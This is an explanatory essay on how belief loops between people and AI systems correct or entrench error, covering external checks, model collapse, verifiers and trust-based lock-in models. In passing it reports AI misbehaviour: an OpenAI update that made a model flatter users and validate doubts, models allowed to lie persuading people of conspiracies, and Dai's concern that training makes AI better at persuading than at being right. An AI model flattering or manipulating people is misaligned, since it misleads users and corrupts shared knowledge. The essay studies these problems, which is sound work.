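# Verifiable and unverifiable domains: when belief loops between people and AI correct error

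## Belief loops and external checks

People now get many of their answers from AI systems, especially large language models, which learn to produce text from very large collections of writing. This creates a belief loop, in which people form beliefs from AI outputs, and AI systems then retrieve what those people say or learn from it and from which answers they prefer. An error in the loop may disappear after one cycle, or it may return looking better supported than before. Researchers disagree about what determines the outcome. Some point to external checks such as proofs and experiments, some to how much people and AI systems trust one another, and some hold that good reasoning can correct itself without any external check.

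### One turn of the loop

A turn of the loop begins with training. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) lists the training data for the company's flagship model: Common Crawl (a public archive of web pages), pages that OpenAI's own crawler collected up to May 2026, conversations from ChatGPT and the coding tool Codex unless users had opted out, and synthetic text from GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6. Preferences enter later, when developers score the model's responses and adjust the model to make high-scoring ones more likely. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the score reflects both whether answers are correct and whether users like them. An April 2025 update added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks to the score. OpenAI withdrew the update within days because the model had started to flatter people and validate their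 doubts, and the company's early assessment was that the clicks had probably made this worse.

Next, a person asks a question and decides how much to trust the answer. In *One AI Signal, Many Human Judgments* (2026), users recorded their own impression before seeing an AI prediction, and the average user gave the prediction about half (0.49) as much weight as that impression. Someone with no prior impression, as is usual with obscure facts, has little to weigh against the answer and probably relies on it more. People also do not reliably accept true claims over false ones. In the experiments in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (2026), models allowed to lie could substantially raise people's belief in conspiracy theories as well as lower it, with no consistent advantage for the truth. Later corrections reversed the false persuasion.

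Then the person rates the answer, or writes something that draws on it. AI text is now common on the web. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) estimates that about 24% of crawlable pages held AI-generated or AI-edited text in August 2026, and that the share has grown by 8.1 percentage points a year since January 2025. The estimate is adjusted for detector errors, since detectors also flag human writing. But it covers wording, and a page that a model only polished may contain no claim that came from the model.

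Finally, AI-written pages can enter the next system's training data. Visokay and colleagues drew their pages from Common Crawl, which OpenAI also lists as a training source. OpenAI filters its data for quality but doesn't say how many AI-written pages remain. Search tools close the loop faster because they let a model retrieve, without retraining, a page that AI wrote last week. Yu, Kim and Kim (2026), in *Retrieval Collapses When AI Pollutes the Web*, describe AI-written pages coming to dominate search results, after which low-quality or hostile material enters the evidence that models retrieve.

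### Drift, lock-in and convergence on truth

A loop can, among other things, make a belief drift, which means the belief changes without new evidence. Druck and Smith (2026) illustrate drift in *RAG Collapse* with a fair die. If ten rolls happen not to include a 2, and the die is reweighted to match those rolls, it can never roll a 2 again. To look for the same effect in models that answer from retrieved pages, they asked a model a question, turned an answer into an article, added the article to the pages the model would consult in the next round, and repeated the process. In 79.6% of 1,528 simulations, the model ended up giving essentially the same answer every time. When asked about the best streamers on the video site Twitch, the model gave ten varied answers at the start, but after five rounds all ten answers named the same people. Those names differed across nine separate runs.

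These results come from simulations that Druck and Smith, two employees of a marketing firm, ran without adding new human writing. They also left out factual questions with one right answer, reasoning that responses to those should agree from the start. The simulations therefore showed a collapse in the variety of opinions, but did not test how a loop treats a factual error.

A belief is locked in when it has become dominant and opposing evidence no longer shifts it. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) gives the examples of belief in an earth-centered universe, from a field with an objective truth, and acceptance of slavery, from a field without one. Drift can end in lock-in, but it doesn't have to, because a good counterexample can still change a drifting belief. Beliefs converge on truth when they approach the right answer as evidence comes in. In Qiu and colleagues'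 mathematical model, the strength of mutual trust determines whether a population of people and one AI adviser converges on the true value or a false one.

Lock-in and convergence on truth look alike to the people involved, because in both cases everyone agrees with growing confidence. Careful reasoning by each person does not remove the difficulty. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) considers a user who updates her beliefs exactly as probability theory prescribes, using examples from a chatbot. She gets closer to the truth if the examples come from the process that generates the facts, but the same updating misleads her if the chatbot picks examples to fit her hypothesis without her knowing.

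### External checks

An external check is a test of a claim whose result does not depend on what the people or AI systems in the loop believe. Running a program and measuring the conductivity of a film are both external checks. The verifier is whatever supplies the result, such as a proof checker, a test suite, an instrument, or an event that happens or fails to happen. Asking a second chatbot that learned from the same web pages is not an external check, because its answer may not be independent of the first chatbot's.

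Language models can treat a repeated report as independent confirmation. In *Provenance-Aware Belief Updating in Human-AI Feedback Loops*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave two small language models a yes-or-no question, one observation, and then up to eight further reports that only relayed that observation. The relays added no evidence, so the models' estimates should not have changed. After ordinary training on the task, eight relays moved the estimates by about one unit of log-odds, equivalent to going from 50% to about 73%. Extra training on where reports come from reduced this movement by about 90%. However, the prompts stated which reports were copies, which web pages rarely do.

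A verifiable domain is a field where external checks are available, cheap and closely tied to truth. All of these come in degrees, and the two best-known attempts to spell out the conditions come from people who train AI systems. Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law*, names five properties of a task:

- Objective truth: "everyone agrees what good solutions are".
- Fast to verify: checking any one solution takes a few seconds.
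- Scalable to verify: many solutions can go through the check at the same time.
- Low noise: the result of the check follows the quality of the solution as tightly as possible.
- Continuous reward: the check can rank many solutions to one problem, where a plain pass or fail could not.

Coding problems with ample test cases and competition math problems with answer keys do well on this list. Wei's contrasting example is a new diet, which anyone can propose in a sentence but which takes years to test on a general population. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy gives a shorter list in *Verifiability*. The setting must be resettable, so that a new attempt can start; efficient, so that many attempts are possible; and rewardable, meaning that an automated process can score each attempt.

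Both lists describe what an AI system can practice at in training, and under Wei's "verifier's law," AI will solve the tasks that score well. The lists are an imperfect guide to whether a belief loop corrects an error. An election cannot be reset, but its result settles a forecast. Continuous reward helps a learning algorithm but does little for a person who wants to know whether one statement is true. The mismatch matters most for objective truth, which Wei defines by agreement, because a loop can produce agreement on a false claim and neither list requires a verifier outside the loop.

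### Where a check can act

A check can act at three points in the loop. One is training, where it determines which responses the developers reinforce. Wei and Karpathy have this use in mind.

An external check can also act when the system produces an answer. A model can write many candidate solutions, and software can discard those that fail. *Intrinsic Selection and Particle Resampling for Inference-Time Scaling Beyond Domain Verifiability* (Giannone, Eyceoz and colleagues, 2026) lists the checks used in different fields: symbolic comparison in mathematics, execution in coding, and a solver in engineering. For healthcare it lists only "semantic" verification, a judgment of what the response means, which is costly and depends on a person or another model. The paper's own method picks answers by how certain the model was while writing them. This matched majority voting among answers on several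 benchmarks, but it is not an external check because the model's certainty is part of the loop.

The remaining point for a check is when a person decides whether to believe the answer, and much then depends on what the person can see. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni et al., 2026), a survey of AI systems that carry out research, describes an experiment in which people gave feedback to a coding agent after seeing only its output. The agent never completed a full task. The faults were in the program's logic, and the output did not show which part was wrong. Once people could see the code, the work converged on a solution. A check in training does not replace one when a person judges the answer, because a model trained on problems with known answers also answers problems without known answers.

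### Fields by degree

Ding and colleagues also rank checks in eight tiers, based on whether passing a check guarantees that the claim is true and how hard it is for a system to pass without justifying the claim. Tier I is proof assistants, which are programs that verify every step of a formal proof. Next come executable tests (II), physical experiments and simulators (III), and citation of sources (IV). The remaining tiers are proxy rewards, including models trained to act as verifiers (V), human expert judgment (VI), weak signals such as agreement among several AI agents (VII), and a model's opinion of its own work (VIII).

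The table below orders fields more broadly and sets the ladder beside them.

| Kind of check | A claim it can settle | What limits it | Tier in Ding and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proof | This theorem follows from these axioms | Someone must first state the claim formally | I |
| Program execution | This function returns 12 for this input | It covers only the cases someone runs | II |
| Experiment | This film conducts electricity | It needs equipment, and reaches only what the instruments measure | III |
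| Resolved forecast | This candidate will win | The answer comes once, after the event | None |
| Slow outcome | This diet lengthens life | It takes years, and other causes mix in | None |
| Documentary evidence | The fire happened in 1874 | Records may be lost, wrong or copied from one another | IV |
| No agreed check | This policy is unjust | People dispute what would settle it | VI to VIII |

The two orderings disagree about resolved forecasts. An election result is as hard to argue away as an instrument reading, so the survey's criteria would put a resolved forecast near the top. It ranks lower here because it arrives late and only once, and a false belief can go round the loop many times in the meantime. In the bottom tiers, an expert's judgment is an external check only to the extent that it rests on something outside the loop. An expert who has read the same AI-written summaries as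 everyone else may add nothing.

The claims in a field also seldom all belong on one tier of the ladder. Ding and colleagues stress that the ladder grades checks, and that a single system's claims can fall on several tiers. In their example of an AI system that runs telescopes, follow-up observations test its decisions about where to point, but nothing tests its interpretation of a spectrum. Similarly, a historical record can often establish when a war began but cannot by itself establish why.

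### Two false claims in the loop

Suppose someone asks a model for a function that counts the working days between two dates, and the function crashes because it calls a library routine that does not exist. If the developers rewarded working code in training, the model will write fewer such functions. If the system runs its code before showing it, the user never sees this one. Otherwise, the user gets an error message on running it. Even if the user posts the function on a forum without running it, and a crawler collects it for the next model, the next person to run it still gets the error. As Ding and colleagues put it, an executable check "either runs or visibly errors", and it takes equally little effort on every turn, however many copies are in circulation. A function that ran smoothly but returned the wrong number of days would be much harder to catch.

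Suppose someone asks the same model when fire destroyed a small town's corn exchange, and it answers 1871. The true year is 1874, and the only record is a local newspaper. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) shows why such errors are to be expected. When facts are arbitrary and can't be inferred from a pattern, a model that has finished only its first stage of training should get them wrong at least as often as the share of them that appeared only once in its training text. If 20% of the birthdays in the text appear only once, the model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. Later training could in principle correct the date, but only if someone had an answer key for provincial fires. The usual scoring also encourages guessing, because it gives a point for a right answer and nothing for "I don't know".

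When the model produces the answer, one warning sign is that it answers the same question differently each time, which suggests it is guessing. Kalai and colleagues asked a model three times for Kalai's birthday, requesting an answer only if the model knew it, and got three different wrong dates. A system could watch for this inconsistency. It could also search the web, which helps if the search finds the newspaper. The user has no prior impression of the year and no error message, and may have to travel to the archive to check the answer.

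So the user puts 1871 on the page of a local history society. Such pages are usually poorly linked, and Visokay and colleagues found the highest share of AI-written or AI-edited text in the poorly linked part of the web, 27.5% compared with 11.6% on the most central sites. A developer who strips AI-written pages from the training data would still keep this one, since a person wrote it. *The social consequences of AI delegation* (2026) argues more generally that filtering can keep text clean but cannot restore the independence of the behavior that produced it. The next model's training data may therefore contain 1871 more often than 1874. Its answers will probably vary less, which removes the warning sign, and a search will turn up a page that seems to confirm them.

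Anyone can still find the correct year in the 1874 newspaper, whatever year the web pages now give. But people can use the wrong year in a talk or a guidebook without causing problems, so they have little reason to check.

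## The view that external checks decide

One view is that external checks determine whether belief loops correct errors. It holds that errors disappear in fields with good checks, however often people and AI systems repeat them, and that beliefs drift in fields without checks. Much of the support for this view comes from research on how AI systems learn, which provides little evidence about what the public comes to believe, so further argument is needed to connect the two.

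### What AI can practice

Wei begins with the difference between finding an answer and checking it. A sudoku takes a long time to solve but only seconds to check. Adding two 900-digit numbers takes about as long to check as to do. Some claims take longer to check than to make. For example, a reader may need longer to check every statement in an essay than the author needed to write it.

Reinforcement learning trains AI by scoring every attempt, so it works best where attempts are easy to check. Wei's verifier's law is the generalization that the easier a task is to verify, the easier it is to train AI to do it, and that AI will solve every task that is both solvable and easy to verify. Wei's main example is AlphaEvolve, a Google system that works by guessing and checking. One suitable problem is to find the smallest hexagon that can hold eleven unit hexagons. Finding a good packing is hard,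 but a computer can measure any candidate immediately, so the system can try a great many.

As broader evidence, Wei points out that most benchmarks, the standard tests of AI ability, are easy to verify and that AI has solved them so far. This evidence is weaker than it looks because, as Wei also notes, a benchmark that is hard to verify is unlikely to become popular. Researchers would therefore have few good scores for AI on hard-to-verify tasks even if it were improving at them.

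Karpathy reaches a similar conclusion by comparing training with ordinary programming, which can automate whatever programmers can specify as rules. Training can automate whatever a developer can verify. Ability at other tasks has to come from generalization, where skill at one task carries over to another, or from imitating human examples, which Karpathy considers a weaker method.

Neither author discusses public belief. An AI system could be poor at history without misleading anyone, if its users knew this and looked elsewhere. Imitation matters for belief loops because, where no check exists, a model learns a field mainly from what people have written and which answers they prefer, and both may already contain the loop's errors. Running a proof checker or a program adds information that was not in the writing.

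### Plausible arguments that no one can test

Wei Dai, a computer engineer known for his work on cryptography and AI safety (not the Wei of the verifier's law), extends the argument from tasks to whole fields. In a comment on *Good AI epistemics as an offramp from the intelligence*, an essay about AI systems as advisers, Dai notes that AI needs far more data than a person does to learn the same thing, but makes up for this by processing a lot of data quickly. He concludes that AI can become superhuman where data or feedback is plentiful, as in games, math and coding, while it lags in philosophy and long-range strategy. Forethought, a research organization that interviewed Dai, asked whether the wisdom of leading systems must fall dangerously behind their raw ability.

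Dai also counts manipulating people among the skills for which feedback is quick and easy to get. A developer can see at once whether a reader liked an argument, as with the thumbs-up clicks in OpenAI's withdrawn update, but may never learn whether the argument was right. Training could therefore make philosophical arguments more convincing much faster than it makes them more correct. Dai's strongest claim is that AI may therefore slow progress in hard-to-verify fields in absolute terms, not just relative to coding, because it will be better at persuading people of bad ideas than at finding good ones. He thinks AI is also doing little for economics, where feedback exists but is slow and noisy.

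Producing more arguments could slow progress. Suppose a philosophy journal receives 100 papers a year, 20 of them sound, and its referees have time to read all 100. AI then raises submissions to 1,000, of which 40 are sound, and nobody can tell which ones are sound without reading them carefully. The referees can still read only 100. If they choose at random, they find about 4 sound papers instead of 20, although twice as many exist. Programmers with 1,000 candidate functions and a good set of tests are in a much better position, because a computer can test every function.

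The slowdown in this example depends on the share of sound papers falling from 20% to 4%. If AI wrote sound papers as often as people do, the referees would still find 20 sound papers. AI could also help with the refereeing, but only if it judged arguments well, and Dai doubts that it does. He relies mostly on his own experience that he can't give an AI a paper from an unfamiliar field and get a trustworthy verdict on its conclusions, while AI has improved quickly at math and coding. Dai hasn't measured whether philosophers are now making more or less progress, and it is hard to see what anyone would count to measure it.

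Rohin Shah, an AI alignment researcher, objected to an earlier form of Dai's argument in the discussion below *The Argument from Philosophical Difficulty* (Dai, 2019). He separated the claim that technology will advance faster than philosophy, as it already did before AI, from the claim that AI will make the gap grow faster. He suspected that AI might even narrow the gap, reasoning that humans are only just capable of philosophical progress, so AI may have more room to improve on them there. He called his intuitions on this extremely fragile and probably wrong.

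Another objection is that laboratory science has to wait for experiments, whereas philosophy needs only thinking, which AI could supply in bulk. Dai accepts that this is plausible, but the extra thinking helps only if it is good, so his worry remains. In *Can AI do philosophy?*, the pseudonymous blogger Bentham's Bulldog grants that philosophical answers are generally unverifiable but still sees reasons to think AI could do philosophy well.

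The claim that AI will help checkable fields more seems fairly secure, since it assumes only that practice with feedback improves a system. The claim of an absolute slowdown needs further assumptions about how many bad arguments AI will produce and how poorly people will tell them from good ones.

### Filtering a model's own output

Research on model collapse, the loss of quality or variety in models trained repeatedly on model-generated data, tests the view more formally. In the basic setup, each model learns from data the previous one produced, and errors build up over the rounds. In *Beyond Model Collapse*, Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues (2024) asked whether a verifier that discards some of the data could prevent this.

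The researchers began with a small model that had learned from 200,000 examples to compute the eigenvalues of a matrix, a set of numbers that characterize it. When the model gave one answer, it was correct to within 1% for 20.2% of matrices. The researchers then had it produce 50 candidate answers for each matrix. At least one candidate was correct for 60.4% of matrices, but the candidate that the model rated most probable was correct for only 19.2%. The model could often produce the right answer without being able to identify it, so an external check could have improved its results.

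Feng and colleagues then worked out how good the verifier has to be, for a simplified task with two possible labels. Suppose a model produces 1,000 labels, of which 400 are right and 600 are wrong. A verifier that keeps 90% of the right labels and 30% of the wrong ones leaves 360 right and 180 wrong. The right labels now outnumber the wrong ones by two to one, and with unlimited data the next model learns the correct rule perfectly.

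If φ is the probability of keeping a right label and ψ the probability of keeping a wrong one, the method works as long as the model's error rate stays below 1 / (1 + ψ/φ). This threshold is 75% in the example and 50% without a verifier. Above it, most of the kept labels are wrong, and the next model learns the opposite of the truth.

So a verifier can make many mistakes and still prevent collapse. That is encouraging for the view, but the result covers only one round of retraining and assumes that the verifier judges each example independently and errs equally often on both labels. The paper's test on news summaries also shows that a more capable outside judge is not always a better check. Llama-3 was worse at filtering summaries written by Llama-2, an older and weaker language model from Meta, than Llama-2 itself was.

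### Where repeated checking leads

Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification*, studied what happens over many rounds when the verifier's mistakes lean in one direction. Their main model is a linear regression, which estimates the unknown numbers that link inputs to an output. The verifier has its own estimate of those numbers, called its "knowledge center," which it never reveals. It only answers yes or no to each data point, and it answers yes when the point is close enough to the center's prediction.

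The process then runs as follows:

1. Fit the model to a small set of real data.
2. Use the fitted model to generate new data, including random variation.
3. Discard every generated point that the verifier rejects.
4. Fit the model again, using only the points that remain, and return to step 2.

The simplest version has one number to estimate. Suppose parcels on a certain route take 10 days on average, with a standard deviation of 1 day. The model has seen a few real deliveries and estimates 9.5. The verifier is a clerk who believes that the average is 11, so the clerk has a bias of 1 day. The clerk accepts any delivery time within 2 days of 11, which means anything from 9 to 13. When the model generates times around 9.5, the clerk rejects many low ones and almost no high ones, so the average of the accepted times is higher than 9.5. That average becomes the new estimate. With a very large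 number of generated times in each round, the arithmetic gives:

| Round | Model's estimate (days) | Distance from the true 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 9.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 10.01 | 0.01 |
| 2 | 10.29 | 0.29 |
| 3 | 10.47 | 0.47 |
| 5 | 10.69 | 0.69 |
| 10 | 10.92 | 0.92 |
| Eventually | 11.00 | 1.00 |

After one round the estimate is almost exactly right, so someone who tested the model then would conclude that the clerk was an excellent verifier. But the estimate keeps moving until it reaches the clerk's belief of 11, which is twice as far from the truth as where it started. If the clerk had believed 10, the estimate would have moved to 10 and stayed there. With no clerk, it would have stayed near 9.5, apart from random variation.

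Yi and colleagues prove a general bound on the expected squared distance between the model's estimate and the verifier's knowledge center. After k rounds, this distance is at most its starting value multiplied by ρ to the power 2k, where ρ is between 0 and 1, plus a noise term that vanishes as the amount of accepted data grows. If ρ were 0.8, ten rounds would reduce the first term to about 1% of its original size. The true value does not appear in the bound, so the estimate ends up close to it only to the extent that the verifier's center is close to it.

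A stricter verifier also doesn't help in the long run. If the clerk accepted only times within 1 day of 11, the estimate would jump to 10.61 in the first round but would still finish at 11. In the paper's simulation, with a bias of 1 and 60 rounds, the estimate converged on the verifier's center, and it converged faster when the verifier was more selective.

Checking still brought large gains in the paper's other experiments. Yi and colleagues trained an image generator on only 500 handwritten digits, then retrained it for 40 rounds on its own images. A second model, the verifier, was trained to tell real digits from generated ones and kept the most realistic 10% of the images of each digit. On a measure of image quality where lower is better, the generator reached 21.17, close to the 17.56 of a generator trained directly on 60,000 real images. The strongest verifier had learned from those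 60,000 images, so it passed on information about real digits that the generator lacked. Verifiers trained on fewer real images led to an early plateau or worse results, and retraining without a verifier badly degraded the images.

Two features of the mathematical model limit how far it applies to belief loops. It uses no real data after the first step, whereas people keep adding new writing and observations to the real loop. Earlier research that Yi and colleagues review found that mixing in real data makes retraining more stable. The model also assumes that one correct set of numbers exists, but Yi and colleagues acknowledge that natural language may have no single true model.

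The results still refine the view that external checks decide. Repeated checking determines where the loop ends up, but it leads to the truth only if the check is unbiased. A proof checker has very little bias about whether a proof is valid, while real test suites have flaws that a model can learn along with the programming. An "external" verifier in this research is external only to the model. It can be a human annotator or a better model, and if the clerk had learned the figure of 11 days from an AI system, the clerk would be part of the loop.

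### How much error gets through

*Grounded Scaling* (Ding and Wang, 2026) gives a limit on how far a flawed verifier can misstate a system's average reward. It uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the gap between two probability distributions, to compare the outcomes the verifier reports with the true outcomes. If this divergence is ε and the reward for any outcome lies between −C and C, the average reward according to the verifier differs from the true average by at most C√(2ε). With C equal to 1 and ε equal to 0.02, the limit is 0.2, so a system that scores 0.9 according to the verifier could have a true average of 0.7. Halving this possible gap requires cutting ε to a quarter, and more training against the same verifier does not shrink the gap.

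Ding and Wang think AI developers are running out of "external arbitration that text is true," rather than text. They propose commercial marketplaces as a source of it, since whether a payment clears or a parcel arrives doesn't depend on what anyone believes. Both work at Alibaba, which runs such marketplaces, and they admit that their evidence is strongest for that kind of business.

Their bound is useful only when someone can estimate ε, which requires comparing the verifier's reports with the truth. That is often possible in code or commerce but usually not in philosophy. Forethought's *AI for AI for Epistemics* raises this problem for tools meant to improve people's reasoning. Developers could optimize such a tool very well for the wrong thing without knowing how to detect the subtle error.

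### Moving the line

People can make an uncheckable question checkable, so the border between checkable and uncheckable fields is not fixed. Wei notes that work done in advance, such as writing an answer key or a set of test cases, can make later checks much easier. Preparation helps less with Wei's example request, "Name a Dutch soccer player," because a list of famous players would cover many correct answers, but someone would still have to look up the others.

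One trip to the archive would be enough for developers to put the right year of the corn exchange fire, 1874, in an answer key, and they could use that key in every later round of training. But if they compiled the key from web pages, it might list the year as 1871. Training would then reward the wrong year, much as the clerk's yes-or-no answers pulled the estimate to 11.

Grading rubrics extend the same idea to open-ended work. A rubric is a list of specific criteria, such as whether an essay on a tax cut considers its effect on government borrowing, which a person or another model can mark one by one. This makes scoring faster and more consistent, and it can catch omissions. But if the people who wrote the criteria share a mistaken view of what tax cuts do, essays that repeat the mistake will score higher.

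It is unclear how far this can go in Dai's hard cases. In reply to Dai, *Good AI epistemics as an offramp from the intelligence* suggested large investments in data and feedback on good "fuzzy reasoning," but its author had no examples ready of what these might look like. In philosophy, a rubric can reward an essay for responding to the best-known objection to its thesis. But philosophers often disagree about whether the response succeeds, and a rubric that scored this would be recording one side's opinion.

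## The view that trust between people and AI decides

Another view is that the outcome depends on how strongly people and AI systems rely on one another. Checking may not help if people give the results almost no weight against what everyone already seems to believe. The most detailed argument for this view is the mathematical model by Qiu and colleagues, in which a population can settle on a false answer even though every member keeps observing the world.

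### The lock-in model

In the model, N agents estimate the same unknown number. In each round, every agent takes a new measurement, which is the true number plus a random error. The errors are independent, with mean zero and standard deviation σ. An agent's private belief is the average of its own measurements so far, and its private confidence is the number of measurements it has taken.

Agents also learn from each other, but they never see each other's measurements. They see only an aggregate belief, which mixes an agent's own measurements with what it has heard. The trust matrix is a table of how much each agent credits every other. A weight of 0 means the agent ignores the other, 0.2 means it counts a fifth of the other's stated confidence, and 1 means it accepts that confidence in full. Each round, agent i applies two equations:

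- Confidence: qᵢ = pᵢ + Σⱼ wᵢⱼqⱼ
- Belief: νᵢ = (pᵢμᵢ + Σⱼ wᵢⱼqⱼνⱼ) / qᵢ

Here p and μ are the agent's private confidence and private average, q and ν are their aggregate counterparts, and wᵢⱼ is the trust that i places in j. The values for the other agents come from the previous round.

These formulas are correct for combining independent sources, but the sources are not independent in the version with one AI and N−1 human users. The users do not talk to each other. The AI gives each user's belief a weight of λ1, which represents how strongly developers train it on what users think, and each user gives the AI a weight of λ2. Each user assumes that the AI's belief is independent of her own, although the AI has learned from her, so she counts part of her own earlier belief as new evidence. This double counting can also happen when published sources copy one another.

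A belief takes two rounds to travel from the users to the AI and back. In the first, the AI adds up the confidence of all the users, which multiplies it by (N−1)λ1. In the second, each user multiplies it by λ2. The full circuit therefore multiplies the echoed confidence by (N−1)λ1λ2. Qiu and colleagues prove that everyone converges on the true value if this product is 1 or less, and that the probability of convergence on the true value is zero if the product is more than 1. Their printed theorem states this for the private average, which cannot be what they mean, because an average of independent measurements approaches the truth at any level of trust. The proof in their appendix is about the aggregate belief.

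With 100 users, the product passes 1 once both weights are above 0.1, and with a million users, once both are above 0.001. Qiu and colleagues call this a weak condition, but add in a footnote that people tend to trust each member of a group less as the group grows. If the AI's weight on each user is 1 divided by the number of users, so that it averages their confidence instead of adding it up, the product equals λ2. Lock-in then requires people to trust the AI more than they trust themselves.

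### A hundred dieters and one AI

Suppose 100 people want to know how much weight a diet takes off. The true average is 2 kg, and individual results have a standard deviation of 5 kg. Each round, every person follows the diet and records one result. The AI records nothing, and nobody starts with an opinion. The product of the number of people and the two trust weights is 100 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 4 if both weights are 0.2, and 0.25 if both are 0.05.

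In round 4 of the high-trust case, a user has four results of her own. The AI states a confidence of 40, which she counts as 8. If her own average is 3 kg and the AI's belief is 2.4 kg, her new belief is (4 × 3 + 8 × 2.4) / 12 = 2.6 kg. The table shows how her confidence grows in later rounds.

| Round | Results per user | Results in the whole group | A user's confidence, trust 0.2 | A user's confidence, trust 0.05 |
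|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 200 | 2 | 2 |
| 4 | 4 | 400 | 12 | 4.5 |
| 6 | 6 | 600 | 54 | 7.1 |
| 10 | 10 | 1,000 | 906 | 12.4 |
| 20 | 20 | 2,000 | 932,060 | 25.8 |

When trust is high, confidence roughly quadruples every two rounds, while each user's own evidence grows by one result a round. From round 11 on, each user is more confident than all the group's results combined could justify. By round 20, a user's confidence is 932,060, and her next result adds 1 to it.

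The earliest results dominate because they have been repeated most often. On even-numbered rounds, results from the first two rounds end up with 75% of the weight in everyone's belief, and results from after round 4 with about 6%. Suppose that by luck the group's average result is 2.8 kg in round 1, 2.4 kg in round 2, and exactly 2 kg from then on. The users' belief then settles at 2.45 kg on even-numbered rounds and 2.54 kg on odd-numbered rounds. The two values differ because a report takes two rounds to return and the two sequences never mix. A user who kept a diary for 1,000 rounds would probably find an average within about 0.3 kg of the truth, but the equations give the diary almost no weight.

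With low trust, each echo is a quarter the size of the one before. At round 20, a user's confidence is 25.8, of which 20 comes from her own results. Her own evidence keeps most of the weight, and her belief slowly approaches 2 kg.

### How wrong a locked-in belief is

Although Qiu and colleagues do not say so, their equations also imply that the locked-in error is proportional to the noise in the measurements. In the high-trust example, the typical error on even-numbered rounds is about 5.5% of σ, or 0.27 kg. If σ were 0.5 kg instead of 5 kg, the error would be 0.03 kg. If a measurement had no noise, as when a proof checker accepts a proof, every user would start with the right answer and the loop would only make them more confident in it.

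So "converges on a false value" can describe an error too small to matter. The high-trust group is also more accurate than the low-trust group for a long time, because trust lets 100 people pool their results. At round 20, a typical low-trust user is wrong by about 0.9 kg. The low-trust group becomes more accurate only after between 140 and 190 rounds.

Whether an error of 0.27 kg matters depends on the size of the effect. If the diet reduced weight by only 0.2 kg, then about one time in four the high-trust group would lock in the false belief that it causes weight gain. Fields with small effects and noisy evidence are therefore the most exposed to such errors, and more so when results arrive late, because the loop can repeat many times before then.

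The proportionality holds only for random error. If all the users exercised more while on the diet, and this added 1 kg to every result, no level of trust would remove the mistake. In the model, everyone also starts with no opinion, but a real AI system could start with a confident false belief and pass it on.

### Checks that overrule testimony

In the equations, the user also averages a measurement with what other agents report, in proportion to the confidence of each, so a measurement never overrules the reports. At round 20, even a study with the weight of 1,000 ordinary results would move a high-trust user's belief only about 0.1% of the way to the study's finding.

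A programmer whose program crashes rejects the AI's assurance that the code works instead of averaging it with the crash. In the model's terms, her trust in the AI on that question drops to zero, and she leaves the loop. If 75 of the 100 users did this, the remaining 25 would give a product of 25 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 1, and beliefs would converge on the truth, including those of the users who still deferred to the AI. Developers could also break the loop with one change, by training the AI on the results of the check instead of users' opinions, which would make λ1 zero.

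High trust is less dangerous in a verifiable domain, because an exact check gives people good reason to stop listening to testimony that contradicts it. A noisy check doesn't justify this, since a dieter who believed only her own 20 results would typically be wrong by 1.1 kg, about four times the error of the locked-in group. For noisy questions, the better remedy is to share evidence instead of conclusions. If the users sent the AI their 2,000 results, its average would typically be wrong by only 0.11 kg, and nobody would count any result twice.

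### When the speed of updating decides

Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge*, use a model in which beliefs always converge and reach a different conclusion. Each person gets one noisy signal about the truth at the start and no evidence afterwards. People then repeatedly average their beliefs with those of the people they listen to and with the output of an AI, which is a weighted average of the population's beliefs. The paper measures how far the final consensus lies from the plain average of the original signals, which is the best estimate available.

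Suppose 80 people in one community received signals averaging 11 and 20 people in another received signals averaging 6. The best estimate is 10. If the larger community has 90% of the influence, the consensus is 10.5. An AI could bring the consensus back to 10 by giving extra weight to the smaller community, but the right amount depends on how separate the communities are and how much each uses the AI, and developers do not know these things exactly.

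Acemoglu and colleagues find that some range of training weights improves the consensus across a whole set of plausible societies if the AI updates slowly enough, but not if it updates too quickly, because it then keeps training on beliefs that it has just shaped. Several local AI systems, each trained on people who know about a particular topic, improve learning in every case the researchers consider. Replacing them with one global system makes learning worse on at least one topic.

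Trust also matters in this model because it sets how much the AI shifts each person's belief, but no threshold of trust separates truth from error. The model leaves out the striking part of Qiu and colleagues' result, that fresh evidence keeps coming in and still fails to correct the group. But it does allow people to listen to each other, while Qiu and colleagues' users hear only the AI.

### Simulated people and real chat logs

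Qiu and colleagues also ran a simulation in ordinary language. They used GPT-4.1-nano, a small OpenAI model, to play 100 people and an authority they consulted. The topics were four claims from a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their minds, such as the claim that population decline is good for future generations. In each round, the authority read the group's beliefs and gave a view, and the simulated people updated their beliefs. The group converged on all four topics. When the topic was whether the American judge Ruth Bader Ginsburg had failed her own ideals by not retiring, the simulated people began spread around the middle of a scale from 0 to 1 and ended near 0.9.

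The instructions may have caused some of this. The researchers told the agents that the authority had expertise and required them to take an unambiguous stance, and the prompt for consulting the authority asked for one of the beliefs the group already held. Both requirements push a group towards agreement, and requiring an unambiguous stance also pushes it away from the middle. The agents also received no new evidence, which Qiu and colleagues suggest adding in future simulations.

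It is also doubtful whether such agents change their minds as people do. *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments* (2026) tested this. The researchers recorded the views of 391 people on topics such as universal basic income before and after a simulated online discussion. They then gave language models each person's starting view, traits and familiarity with the topic, showed them the same material and asked them to respond as that person would. The models did this poorly.

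Qiu and colleagues looked for evidence from real users in WildChat, a collection of 837,989 conversations that 167,062 people had with ChatGPT models over a year. They extracted the concepts in people's messages, arranged them in a tree from general to specific, and measured diversity by how far apart two randomly chosen concepts were in the tree. Most of the analysis covered concepts related to morality, politics or religion. If the loop narrows what people think about, diversity should fall over time, and the trend should turn downwards when a new version of the model, trained on more recent human data, replaces the old one.

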